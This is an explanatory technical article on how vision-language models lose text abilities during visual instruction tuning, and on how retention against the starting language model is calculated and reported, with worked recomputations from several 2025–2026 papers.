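# Loss of language abilities when vision-language models are instruction-tuned, and how retention is measured

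## How an image-reading model is built from a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. Builders usually take a finished text-only model, the starting LLM (large language model), attach an existing network that converts images into numbers, and train the combination on images paired with instructions and answers.

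The resulting model can describe a photograph or read a chart, but it often scores lower than the starting LLM on tasks that involve no image, such as solving maths problems, writing code or following instructions about the format of a reply. This loss is called language forgetting. *LinguDistill* (Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of language ability that further tuning does not easily undo, and *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports gaps of ten points or more on several text tests in publicly released models.

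### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce a reply, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are several billion numbers set during training. A training algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. Freezing a weight means keeping it fixed during training.

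Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it, and its value at any point is the token's hidden state. Vicuna-7B, the starting LLM in the example below, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of heads that work side by side, 32 per layer in Vicuna-7B. A head multiplies each hidden state by three weight matrices, $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query $q_i$ of the current token with the keys $k_j$ of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values $v_j$ weighted by those shares:

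$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of each key vector. Changing $W_q$ or $W_k$ alters how much attention a head gives each token, while changing $W_v$ alters the information it takes from those tokens. Because the attention shares add up to one, a head has to attend to some tokens even when no earlier token is relevant.

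The feed-forward part processes each token separately. In Vicuna-7B, it has 11,008 neurons per layer. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the hidden state. Researchers commonly think the feed-forward weights store much of a model's factual knowledge, and Choi and colleagues use this to explain why image training lowers scores on knowledge tests less than scores on tests of exact format.

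### The two stages of training

The standard example is LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues built entirely from public data (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). It is old for the field but cheap to reproduce, and researchers were still using it as a testbed in October 2026, for example in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026).

LLaVA-1.5 has three components:

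- The image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions. It cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares and outputs 1,024 numbers for each.
- The connector, or projector, is a small two-layer network. It converts each of those vectors into one of 4,096 numbers, the length of a Vicuna-7B embedding.
- The language model is Vicuna 1.5, a version of Meta's Llama 2 tuned for conversation, with 7 or 13 billion weights.

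The 576 converted vectors join the embedded words of the user's question in a single sequence. The language model then processes the vectors exactly as it processes words.

Training starts with the alignment stage, in which the model learns to produce captions for 558,000 images. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, so only the connector changes. It has about 21 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the smaller Vicuna. The error signal still passes back through the frozen language model to the connector, which learns to produce vectors that Vicuna can use without being changed itself. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the original LLaVA, compares this to training a visual tokenizer for a frozen LLM.

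This stage cannot harm text skills, because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged and a prompt without an image never passes through the connector. The model therefore computes the same probabilities for a text-only prompt as the starting LLM. Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) likewise state in *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* that after alignment the model has modest visual ability and unimpaired language.

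Visual instruction tuning comes next. The encoder remains frozen, but the connector and all the weights of the language model now change. The training objective is the same in both stages. For an image $X_v$, an instruction $X_{\text{inst}}$ and an answer $X_a$ of $L$ tokens, training raises

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{inst}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{inst}}, x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $i$. Only the answer counts towards the score; the image and the instruction merely condition it. What differs between the stages is $\theta$, the set of weights that may move: first the connector alone, then the connector and the language model together.

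LLaVA-1.5's tuning data contain 665,000 examples. GPT-4 wrote about 158,000 of them, using captions and object positions to produce conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images. Most of the rest come from academic datasets, and 310,000 examples, nearly half the total, belong to sets whose prompts limit the answer to a single word, a short phrase or the letter of an option. Another 40,000 are chat conversations without images.

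This second stage can damage text skills because it changes the weights that process every text prompt. If a change improves answers about images but makes essays worse, the only training data that penalizes it is the 40,000 text-only conversations, 6% of the mixture. Liu and colleagues credited these conversations with longer and multilingual replies about images and did not present them as protection for text skills. The conversations still matter for interpreting later work that compares against vanilla tuning, which updates all the language model's weights with no measure against forgetting. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, use the unmodified LLaVA recipe as their "naive" baseline, although it already includes this small amount of text.

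Builders accept the risk of updating the language model because keeping it frozen throughout tends to produce a weaker VLM. In *VILA* (2023), freezing the language model during image-text training did not reduce accuracy on questions posed without examples, but it made the model worse at learning a task from four examples in the prompt. *VILA*'s explanation is that training only the connector aligns images with text at a shallow level, whereas updating the language model also aligns them in the deeper layers.

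Newer models mostly keep the order. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the general recipe and lists LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo among the models that follow it. But the scale has changed a great deal. Before instruction tuning, Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL's connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then all the model's weights on roughly two trillion, with text-only data in the mixture (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

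Freezing the language model in the first stage is also meant to protect its existing abilities. The *PLaMo 2.1-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes freezing an LLM that already followed instructions in order to keep that behaviour and its safety guardrails. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) warns that an untrained connector feeds the language model misaligned signals, and that updating the model on those signals could degrade its language. *StepX-Edge* (2026) instead describes updating the whole language model during alignment for faster adaptation, so the first stage is not guaranteed to preserve that model's language abilities.

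Some developers avoid the two-part construction and train on text and images together from an early point. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, found this more effective than adding vision late. A model trained this way may have no finished text-only predecessor to compare it with when measuring the loss of language abilities.

### Three losses that share a name

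Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's abrupt loss of something it had learned when it trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two, and found that a single round of training on the second set spoiled its answers to the first. Ratcliff (1990) found the same in networks that modelled human recognition memory, even for material they had learned well. This happens because a network stores old and new learning in the same weights. Language forgetting is one case, in which a model trained on text then trains on images.

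Papers on VLMs also use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for a loss of image-classification ability. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), which tests a VLM as an image classifier. The VLM receives a picture and a list of labels, with an instruction to answer with exactly one label, and GPT-3.5 judges the reply. The team tested four model families, including LLaVA, on four standard small-image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet), and compared each VLM with its own image encoder alone. Nearly all the VLMs performed worse than their encoders. Sometimes they chose the wrong label, but they also listed several labels at once or gave a loose description, such as "a picture of a fish in a tank" where the label was "aquarium fish".

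When the team tuned LLaVA further on one image set at a time, its accuracy on the other sets rose at first, then fell with more tuning. The model also began to give answers from the tuned set whatever the question. EMT measures these failures against the image encoder, which stayed frozen in LLaVA and so lost no ability. An EMT score therefore doesn't measure whether the model still writes code as well as its starting LLM.

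The term is also commonly used when a VLM learns a series of visual tasks and training on a later one overwrites an earlier one. *CRAM* (2026) belongs to a line of work on this problem called multimodal continual instruction tuning. The loss is sometimes temporary. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026), a model called Janus-Pro was trained on seven such tasks in turn. Its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell to 17.5 after a captioning task and later recovered to within 0.6% of its peak. Srivastava and colleagues studied both problems in one paper. They measured text skills after ordinary LLaVA training, then divided the LLaVA-1.5 data into groups, tuned on each group in turn, and tracked text and visual scores together.

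### Why text skill matters in a model that reads images

Srivastava and colleagues point out that a user may begin with a text question, add a picture to refine it, and then return to text, all in one conversation with one model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* requires a VLM to match or surpass its text-only counterpart on language tests.

Answering questions about images also takes language skill. In one demonstration in the LLaVA-1.5 paper, the model reads an identity card and returns the details in JSON, a strict data format, so it must both read accurately and follow the format exactly. When Liu and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-weight Vicuna with the 13-billion-weight version and kept the same image encoder, the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation about images, rose from 31.1 to 36.1. None of their other changes affected that score as much.

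The Meta study also found evidence that language training helps vision. It trained models from scratch on a fixed 50 billion tokens of image data plus between zero and 200 billion tokens of plain text. Scores in all four categories of visual test rose with the amount of text. This does not establish how much visual accuracy a finished VLM loses when its text skills decline.

### The main text tests

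Studies of language forgetting mostly draw on the same public tests, which researchers wrote for text-only models.

| Test | Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | The chosen option |
| ARC | Multiple-choice school science questions, in an easy and a challenge set | The chosen option |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems that take several steps | The final number |
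| MATH-500 | 500 competition maths problems | The final answer |
| MBPP | Short Python programs to write from a brief description | Whether the code passes test cases |
| HumanEval | 164 Python functions to complete from a description | Whether the code passes test cases |
| IFEval | 541 prompts with verifiable instructions, such as a minimum length or a required phrase | Whether the reply obeys each instruction |
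| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 kinds of reasoning problem that earlier language models found difficult | The final answer |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. Choi and colleagues call a test format-sensitive when a program grades it by a strict rule on the form of the output, and they include IFEval and GSM8K with written-out reasoning in that group. A model can work out the right number on a GSM8K problem and still get no credit because the number isn't where the program looks for it. This is less likely on MMLU and ARC, where the grader can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options.

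## How retention against the reference model is calculated

To measure language forgetting, researchers give the same text tests to the VLM and a reference LLM, ideally the one the VLM was built from, and compare the scores. For a single test, the comparison is a difference or a ratio. Most studies combine five to twelve tests into one figure, and the choice of average can change that figure more than the remedy being studied does.

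### One test

Let $r$ be the reference LLM's score on a test, $v$ the score of the VLM after vanilla tuning, and $m$ the score of a VLM trained with some remedy against forgetting. Three quantities are in common use:

$$\text{point difference} = v - r$$

$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{v}{r} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{m - v}{r - v} \times 100\%$$

For the remedied model, $m$ takes the place of $v$ in the point difference and the retention ratio.

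In *NeuPAT*, for example, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B into a VLM twice, once with vanilla tuning and once with NeuPAT, their method of limiting how far selected neurons may change. The original model scored 64.6 on MATH-500, the vanilla VLM 50.4 and the NeuPAT version 56.4. Vanilla tuning lowered the score by 14.2 points, or 71 of the 500 problems, for a retention ratio of 78%. NeuPAT recovered 6.0 of those points, a recovery rate of 42%, and raised retention to 87%.

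Retention and recovery can differ widely for the same model. Retention is a percentage of the reference score, so a model can lose a good deal and still retain 87%. Recovery is a percentage of the loss caused by vanilla tuning, so it also depends on how harmful that training run was. A remedy can have a high recovery rate because it works well or because there was very little to recover.

Both ratios are unreliable when the denominator is near zero and undefined when it is zero. Llama 3.1 8B, which Jin and colleagues also tested, scored 0.00 on bAbI, a set of reasoning questions about very short stories, so it has no retention ratio on that test. Qwen2.5-14B scored 60.41 on the challenge set of ARC both before and after vanilla tuning, so its loss was zero and its recovery rate is undefined.

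### Several tests

With $n$ tests, $r_i$ and $v_i$ are the two models' scores on test $i$. One way to combine them is to average each model's scores and then divide, which gives the ratio of averages:

$$R_{\text{RoA}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i} = \frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The alternative is to divide first, test by test, and then average the results. This is the average of ratios:

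$$R_{\text{AoR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

A little algebra shows how they differ. The ratio of averages is also an average of the per-test ratios, but a weighted one:

$$R_{\text{RoA}} = \sum_i w_i \frac{v_i}{r_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the test's share of the reference LLM's total score, so tests on which the reference LLM scored higher count for more. The average of ratios gives every test the same weight, including tests on which the reference LLM scored very low.

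The retention table in *SMAR* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares LLaVA-1.5-13B with the language model it was built on, Vicuna-13B, on six tests. Five are described above, and the sixth, C-Eval, consists of Chinese multiple-choice exam questions.

| Test | Vicuna-13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.9 | 51.7 | 95.9% |
| C-Eval | 35.0 | 19.1 | 54.6% |
| GSM8K | 38.1 | 34.2 | 89.8% |
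| BBH | 50.1 | 48.0 | 95.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.5 | 38.3 | 73.0% |
| MBPP | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Average of the column | 38.9 | 31.9 | 68.2% |

Xia and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-13B retains 82.0% of its language ability. They calculate this by dividing its average score, 31.9, by the reference model's average, 38.9. Averaging the six individual retention ratios instead gives 68.2%, which they do not report.

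Nearly all of the gap comes from MBPP, the Python test. MBPP makes up 1.5% of Vicuna's total score, so the fall from 3.6 to zero hardly affects the ratio of averages. In the average of ratios, MBPP has a weight of one sixth, so the same fall has a much larger effect. Without MBPP, the two methods almost agree, at 83.3% and 81.8%.

Neither treatment of MBPP is clearly right. The 82.0% figure gives almost no weight to a complete failure on one test, while the 68.2% figure gives full weight to a test on which the reference LLM solved almost nothing. Vicuna's score there also looks like a poor measure of programming skill, since the smaller Vicuna-7B scored 13.8 in the same evaluation. Xia and colleagues attribute LLaVA-1.5's score of zero to a failure to follow the code format in the examples. If so, the model lost its ability to follow the format more than its ability to program.

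### Which average to use

Both methods are in current use. *ReTrace* (2026), a study of how far a VLM can compress its image tokens, uses the average of ratios. It reports that a model keeping 22.2% of the image tokens preserves 90.7% of its original performance. This figure is the average of the model's scores after each is divided by the uncompressed model's score.

Some guides to reporting results reject that method. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) says the arithmetic average of normalised quantities is always wrong. In its example, dividing each program's old running time by its new one and averaging the results gives 2.6, which would mean a change made the programs 2.6 times faster on average. Dividing new time by old time for the same programs also gives an average of 2.6, which would mean the change made them slower.

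*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recommends the geometric mean for scores normalised to a reference, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ ratios. This removes the contradiction, because inverting every ratio inverts the result. The serious drawback for retention is that a single zero makes the product zero, so LLaVA-1.5-13B would be scored as retaining 0% of its language ability on the six tests above.

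The objection to the arithmetic average is weaker for retention than for program speed, because the original model is the natural baseline and its score is always the denominator. Averaging the ratios is a sensible way to estimate what share of its score a model keeps on a typical test. However, the average doesn't distinguish a large loss in points from a small loss that is a large percentage of a tiny score. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which averages relative changes over 19 pairs of model and test, warns that a pair with a small baseline can contribute a large relative change.

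### Correcting for guesses

Multiple-choice tests add a complication, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = s + (1-s)/k$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{ka - 1}{k - 1}$$

*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction on the ground that training can destroy a model's knowledge but not its chance of guessing correctly. The base model, Janus-Pro-7B, answers about 49% of MMLU's four-option questions correctly. The formula reduces this to 32.3%, the estimated share of questions whose answers the model knows and could therefore forget.

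Dividing one corrected accuracy by another gives a corrected retention ratio, where $c = 1/k$ is the score from pure guessing and all scores are fractions:

$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{v - c}{r - c}$$

Correcting for chance lowers LLaVA-1.5-13B's retention on ARC-Challenge from 73% to 48%. The questions have four options, so the chance level is 25%. LLaVA-1.5's score of 38.3 is 13.3 points above that, and Vicuna's 52.5 is 27.5 points above. On MMLU, retention falls only from 96% to 92%, because Vicuna scored well above chance and LLaVA-1.5 lost little.

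On C-Eval, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 19.1, below the 25 expected from guessing, so its corrected retention is negative. Losing knowledge does not normally push a score below the guessing level, so it is more likely that some replies contained no option the grader could read. The formula does not account for such replies.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to measure how much accuracy a VLM keeps on visual questions when the image is removed. Its corrected ratio compares pooled above-chance accuracies without clipping at 0 or 100%, and is defined only if the model beats chance with the image. Gemma-3 failed to do so on one pool of questions. InternVL3-9B beat chance by only 2.6 points, so its ratio was defined but unstable.

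### Where SMAR's gain comes from

SMAR is a training method for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. It encourages some of those networks to specialise in images or in text. Xia and colleagues applied it to Mixtral 8×7B. Retention, calculated as a ratio of averages over the same six tests, was 86.6% with SMAR, compared with 81.6% for an unprotected baseline.

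| Test | Mixtral 8×7B | Baseline VLM | VLM with SMAR | Gain from SMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.0 | 67.6 | 68.0 | +0.4 |
| C-Eval | 55.0 | 47.4 | 46.8 | −0.6 |
| GSM8K | 67.2 | 57.1 | 57.0 | −0.1 |
| BBH | 68.8 | 62.0 | 61.8 | −0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.0 | 77.0 | 79.3 | +2.3 |
| MBPP | 49.0 | 10.4 | 28.4 | +18.0 |
| Sum | 394.0 | 321.5 | 341.3 | +19.8 |

MBPP accounts for 18.0 of the 19.8 points gained, or 91%. Retention on the other five tests rises only from 90.2% to 90.7%. Using the average of ratios instead makes MBPP's share of the gain even larger.

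The MBPP score, which produces the headline improvement, also varies widely with the thresholds that control SMAR. Xia and colleagues tried four settings and got MBPP scores of 15.8, 9.2, 36.4 and 28.4, while MMLU stayed between 65.6 and 68.0. The lowest MBPP score is below the unprotected baseline.

Xia and colleagues left HumanEval and IFEval out of the average because both VLMs far outscored Mixtral on them. Their Mixtral had no prior instruction tuning, so training on image instructions also taught it to follow instructions, and they wanted to separate that gain from the retention of older abilities. This aim is reasonable, and the omission lowers the retention they report. With the two tests included, it would be 94.8% for the baseline and 100.5% for SMAR. But they also suspect that SMAR improved on MBPP because it was better at following instructions, particularly at keeping to the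 code format. If so, their reason for excluding the other two tests applies to MBPP as well.

SMAR looks less effective when measured by recovery rate. It recovered 19.8 of the 72.5 summed points that the baseline lost, or 27%.

### Recomputing NeuPAT's percentages

Jin and colleagues report that multimodal tuning causes an average drop of about 39.8% across key language evaluations, and that NeuPAT recovers 94.5% of the degradation on 11 language tests. Their results for Qwen3-4B can be used to check both figures. The last two columns in the table below are calculated from the scores.

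| Test | Original LLM | Vanilla tuning | NeuPAT | Retention, vanilla | Recovery, NeuPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 47.83 | 37.12 | 53.88 | 77.6% | 156% |
| bAbI | 13.20 | 2.68 | 10.67 | 20.3% | 76% |
| DROP | 15.30 | 9.90 | 15.74 | 64.7% | 108% |
| LogiQA2 | 35.94 | 32.95 | 36.39 | 91.7% | 115% |
| MATH-500 | 64.60 | 50.40 | 56.40 | 78.0% | 42% |
| MBPP | 65.80 | 62.60 | 66.60 | 95.1% | 125% |
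| GSM8K | 86.20 | 83.47 | 85.97 | 96.8% | 92% |
| SocialIQA | 50.10 | 46.78 | 50.26 | 93.4% | 105% |
| CoQA | 67.53 | 67.37 | 69.53 | 99.8% | 1,350% |
| GPQA | 36.38 | 34.15 | 37.27 | 93.9% | 140% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.97 | 55.72 | 56.91 | 99.6% | 476% |

(DROP and CoQA test reading comprehension, LogiQA2 logical reasoning, SocialIQA common sense about social situations, and GPQA graduate-level science.)

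The 39.8% matches the mean relative drop on BBH, bAbI, DROP and MATH-500, the four of the 11 tests with the largest relative losses. Half of it comes from bAbI, where the score fell from 13.2 to 2.7. Averaging the scores before calculating the drop gives a loss of 29% on the same four tests.

Over all 11 tests, the loss is much smaller. The average score falls from 48.99 to 43.92, a loss of 10.3% as a ratio of averages. The loss is 17.2% using the average of ratios and 22.7% using the geometric mean. Inverted ratios cause the same problem here. The original LLM scores on average 1.49 times as high as the vanilla VLM, which would suggest a loss of 33%. All these figures describe one pair of models. The 10.3% seems the best short description of the overall change, as long as the bAbI result is reported with it.

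The recovery figure needs a different explanation. The averages for Qwen3-4B give

$$\frac{49.06 - 43.92}{48.99 - 43.92} = \frac{5.14}{5.07} = 101.4\%$$

which is higher than the 94.5% in the paper's abstract. The appendix accounts for the difference. It lists the same 11 tests for five more starting LLMs, and the recovery rates calculated from their averages are 101.5% for Qwen3-0.6B, 89.2% for Phi-4-Mini, 80.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 111.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. The mean over all six models is 94.5%. Jin and colleagues do not write out the formula, but the match makes this the likely source.

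That mean lets a surplus on one model cancel a shortfall on another. Capping each recovery rate at 100% would lower it to 92.1%. Cancellation between tests matters more. Qwen3-4B has a recovery rate of 101.4%, but its MATH-500 score is still 8.2 points below the original model's, which matters to anyone who needs the model for maths. Its BBH score, now 6.1 points above the original's, makes up most of that deficit in the average.

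Averaging the recovery rates of the individual tests would be even worse. Vanilla tuning lowered CoQA by only 0.16 points, and NeuPAT then raised it by 2.16, which gives the 1,350% in the table. With that entry included, the mean over the 11 tests is about 253%. Recovery rates only make sense for losses clearly larger than the noise in the scores.

### Forgetting as a difference of harmonic means

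Srivastava and colleagues use a measure that runs in the opposite direction, so that a positive number means a loss. They treat the making of a VLM as a series of tasks, of which learning text is task 1 and learning from images is task 2. Srivastava and colleagues define forgetting of task $t$ after training on task $k$ as

$$\Delta_t(k) = \omega_t(1) - \omega_t(k), \qquad \omega = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/a_i}$$

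Here $\omega_t(k)$ is the harmonic mean of the accuracies $a_i$ on the $n$ tests for task $t$, measured after training on task $k$. Language forgetting after ordinary LLaVA training is $\Delta_1(2)$, the harmonic mean of the text scores before image training minus the harmonic mean afterwards. A negative value means the text scores improved.

Their results for Pythia-1.4B, a small language model without instruction tuning, illustrate the calculation. The largest loss was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 48.98 to 40.91. On WSC273, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, it fell from 70.70 to 67.40. It fell by less than a point on both Winogrande, a larger test of the same kind, and the easy set of ARC, and stayed at 27.47 on ARC-Challenge. The harmonic mean fell from 47.68 to 45.51, which gives a forgetting of 2.18 when calculated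 from the unrounded means. With ordinary averages, forgetting would have been 2.49.

Srivastava and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because the worst-performing test dominates it, which puts pressure on a method to do well everywhere. Its derivative shows how strong the effect is:

$$\frac{\partial \omega}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\omega^2}{n\,a_i^2}$$

For Pythia-1.4B, a one-point loss on ARC-Challenge would lower the harmonic mean by about 0.60 points, while the same loss on WSC273 would lower it by only 0.09. Either loss would lower an ordinary average of five tests by 0.20 points.

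The harmonic mean is most sensitive to the lowest score, but the test with that score may not be the one where the model has the most to lose. Pythia-1.4B scores 27.47 on ARC-Challenge, barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it had almost no ability to lose on that test. As a result, the harmonic mean shows less forgetting than an ordinary average would, even though one test fell by eight points. Low scores on open-ended tests cause a similar problem. On the six tests in Xia and colleagues' table, Vicuna-13B has a harmonic mean of 15.4 and LLaVA-1.5-13B has zero, entirely because of MBPP.

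For tests with different scoring rules, such as accuracy and exact match, Srivastava and colleagues switch to a percentage change, $(r - v)/r \times 100\%$, which equals 100% minus the retention ratio.

### One score for text and vision

A model could retain all its text skills by learning nothing about images, so a remedy has to do well on both. Some papers combine the two results in a single number. Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, use the H-score, the harmonic mean of a score for old abilities and a score for a new one:

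$$H = \frac{2\,A_{\text{up}}\,A_{\text{down}}}{A_{\text{up}} + A_{\text{down}}}$$

*Model-Dowser* trains a finished VLM on one more visual task. $A_{\text{down}}$ is the score on that new task, and $A_{\text{up}}$ is the average accuracy on six visual question-answering tests that the model could already do. The paper's H-score therefore measures retention of earlier visual skills, not text-only skills, though the formula works for either.

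One of their comparisons shows why they prefer the H-score to an ordinary average. When they fully fine-tuned the last 20 language-model layers of NVILA-Lite-2B, a small VLM, to caption COCO images, its caption score rose from 26.1 to 98.5, but its accuracy on the earlier tests fell from 62.3 to 24.9. The ordinary average rose from 44.2 to 61.7, which would suggest success, while the H-score rose only from 36.8 to 39.7. The H-score can never exceed twice the smaller of its two inputs, so a very high caption score can't make up for the lost accuracy.

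To apply this to language forgetting, let $T$ be the text result and $V$ the visual result:

$$H = \frac{2TV}{T+V}$$

An untouched language model has perfect text retention and no visual ability, so its H-score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 50. For Jin and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, vanilla tuning produced averages of 43.92 on text and 60.98 on images, for an H-score of 51.1. With NeuPAT, the averages were 49.06 and 61.05, for an H-score of 54.4. Almost all of the improvement comes from text, which is visible only in the separate averages.

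The two inputs also need comparable scales, which they often lack. Hwang and colleagues score captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100; their own method reached 123.6 with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Replacing the text average with a retention ratio also changes the balance between the inputs. For the vanilla Qwen3-4B model, an extra point on the text average adds 0.68 to the H-score and an extra point on the visual average adds 0.35. If $T$ is the retention ratio instead, the same text point adds 0.67 and the visual point adds 0.71, so the change of units alone doubles the effect of the visual average.

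### What a retention report should state

A paper helps readers most by publishing the raw score on every test for the reference LLM, the vanilla VLM and the VLM with the remedy. Readers can then calculate any of the ratios above, as they can from the tables by Xia and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues. The paper should also name the exact reference checkpoint and give the formula behind any headline percentage, including which tests and models were averaged. It should report the chance level for multiple-choice tests and show the visual scores beside the text scores.

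An overall figure can't replace the individual results. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in text-only models after further training, as the change relative to the original model. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-weight Qwen 3 model gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on IFEval but lost 16.4% in multilingual robustness. *CapTrack* sorts losses into bands, from "none" for less than 1% through "major" for 10 to 20% to "catastrophic" beyond 20%. A severity label should come with the averaging method, because the method can change the band. LLaVA-1.5-13B's loss over Xia and colleagues' six tests is 18% by the ratio of averages, which is major, but 32% by the average of ratios, which is catastrophic.

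Every report also needs an estimate of noise. Colasurdo and colleagues count an ability as retained when the new score is within evaluation noise of the old one, which is a better standard than whether the score fell. In *Staying VIGILant* (2026), a training method changed a VLM's MMLU and GSM8K scores by less than 0.2 points, but the standard deviation across three random seeds was about 0.3, so the changes are not evidence of forgetting or improvement.

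The number of questions also limits how precisely retention can be measured. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ independent questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. This is 2.2 points for an accuracy of 56.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and 3.9 points for an accuracy near 50% on HumanEval's 164 functions. SMAR's 3.1-point advantage over its baseline on HumanEval is a difference of five functions.

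Since both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison can be more precise than these separate errors suggest. *Same Reward, Different Skills* uses a paired bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement 10,000 times, keeps both models' results for each question together, and recalculates the retention ratio each time. The spread of these ratios gives a 95% interval, but it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Measuring how much the result depends on a single training run requires repeating the training with different seeds, which takes far more compute.

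Recovery rates need the most care, because they divide any noise in the score after the remedy by a loss that may be small. When Jin and colleagues varied the number of prompts that NeuPAT uses to select neurons, the MATH-500 score ranged from 52.0 to 56.4 and the recovery rate from 11% to 42%. Their main results use the setting that gave 42%.

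## What can distort a retention figure

A VLM's retention figure can vary widely depending on the reference model and on how researchers run and grade the tests. Some of these choices change a score more than image training does.

### The reference model

Researchers who train a VLM themselves can use the checkpoint they started from as the reference. For a released model, the starting LLM may be unknown. Choi and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they call the text-only model a comparison point and do not assume that image training started from it. The developer may have used an unreleased checkpoint or added more text training along the way, and either would affect the retention figure.

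One of their controls suggests how large this error could be. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M is another text-only release from the same family, with extra training for long documents. It matches Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval but scores 5.5 points higher on GSM8K and 4.0 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. If this model were the reference, Qwen2.5-VL's loss would grow from 14.3 to 19.8 points on GSM8K and shrink from 9.8 to 5.8 points on GPQA-Diamond.

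Some comparisons show large gains. Qwen3-VL-2B scores 27.5 points higher on GSM8K than its reference, Qwen3-1.7B, though 5.2 points lower on IFEval. Image training is unlikely to have taught the model that much arithmetic. Alibaba may have given Qwen3-VL-2B more text training, or the reference may have scored poorly under the test settings, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

A reference model without instruction tuning can inflate the retention figure, because it gains from any instruction data, with or without images. The Mixtral 8×7B that Xia and colleagues started from scored 22.2 on IFEval, and their three image-tuned versions scored between 47.5 and 50.7. HumanEval scores rose from 23.2 to between 43.9 and 49.4. LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose starting LLM already followed instructions, went from 50.3 to 48.9 on IFEval in the same evaluation. The unprotected Mixtral VLM scored 48.7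 on IFEval, almost the same as LLaVA-1.5, but its retention ratio is 219% and LLaVA-1.5's is 97%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the reference models' scores.

Xia and colleagues left IFEval and HumanEval out of the average, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same kind of gain can appear on other tests. They also evaluated MoE-LLaVA, a VLM built on Microsoft's Phi-2, which had no instruction tuning either. MoE-LLaVA scored 70.9 on ARC-Challenge, one of the six tests they kept, compared with 53.2 for Phi-2, while its MMLU score was 9.5 points lower than Phi-2's. The ARC-Challenge gain probably reflects learning how to answer the questions more than new knowledge of science.

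A fairer reference would be the same starting LLM after an equal amount of text-only instruction tuning. Choi and colleagues ran this control on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model scored 59.9 on IFEval before further tuning, 43.6 after 10,000 steps of image tuning, and 55.8 after 10,000 steps of text-only tuning. The image-tuned model's retention is therefore 73% against the starting LLM and 78% against the text-tuned one. The 73% figure reflects the total loss, while the 78% figure comes closer to the loss specific to image training.

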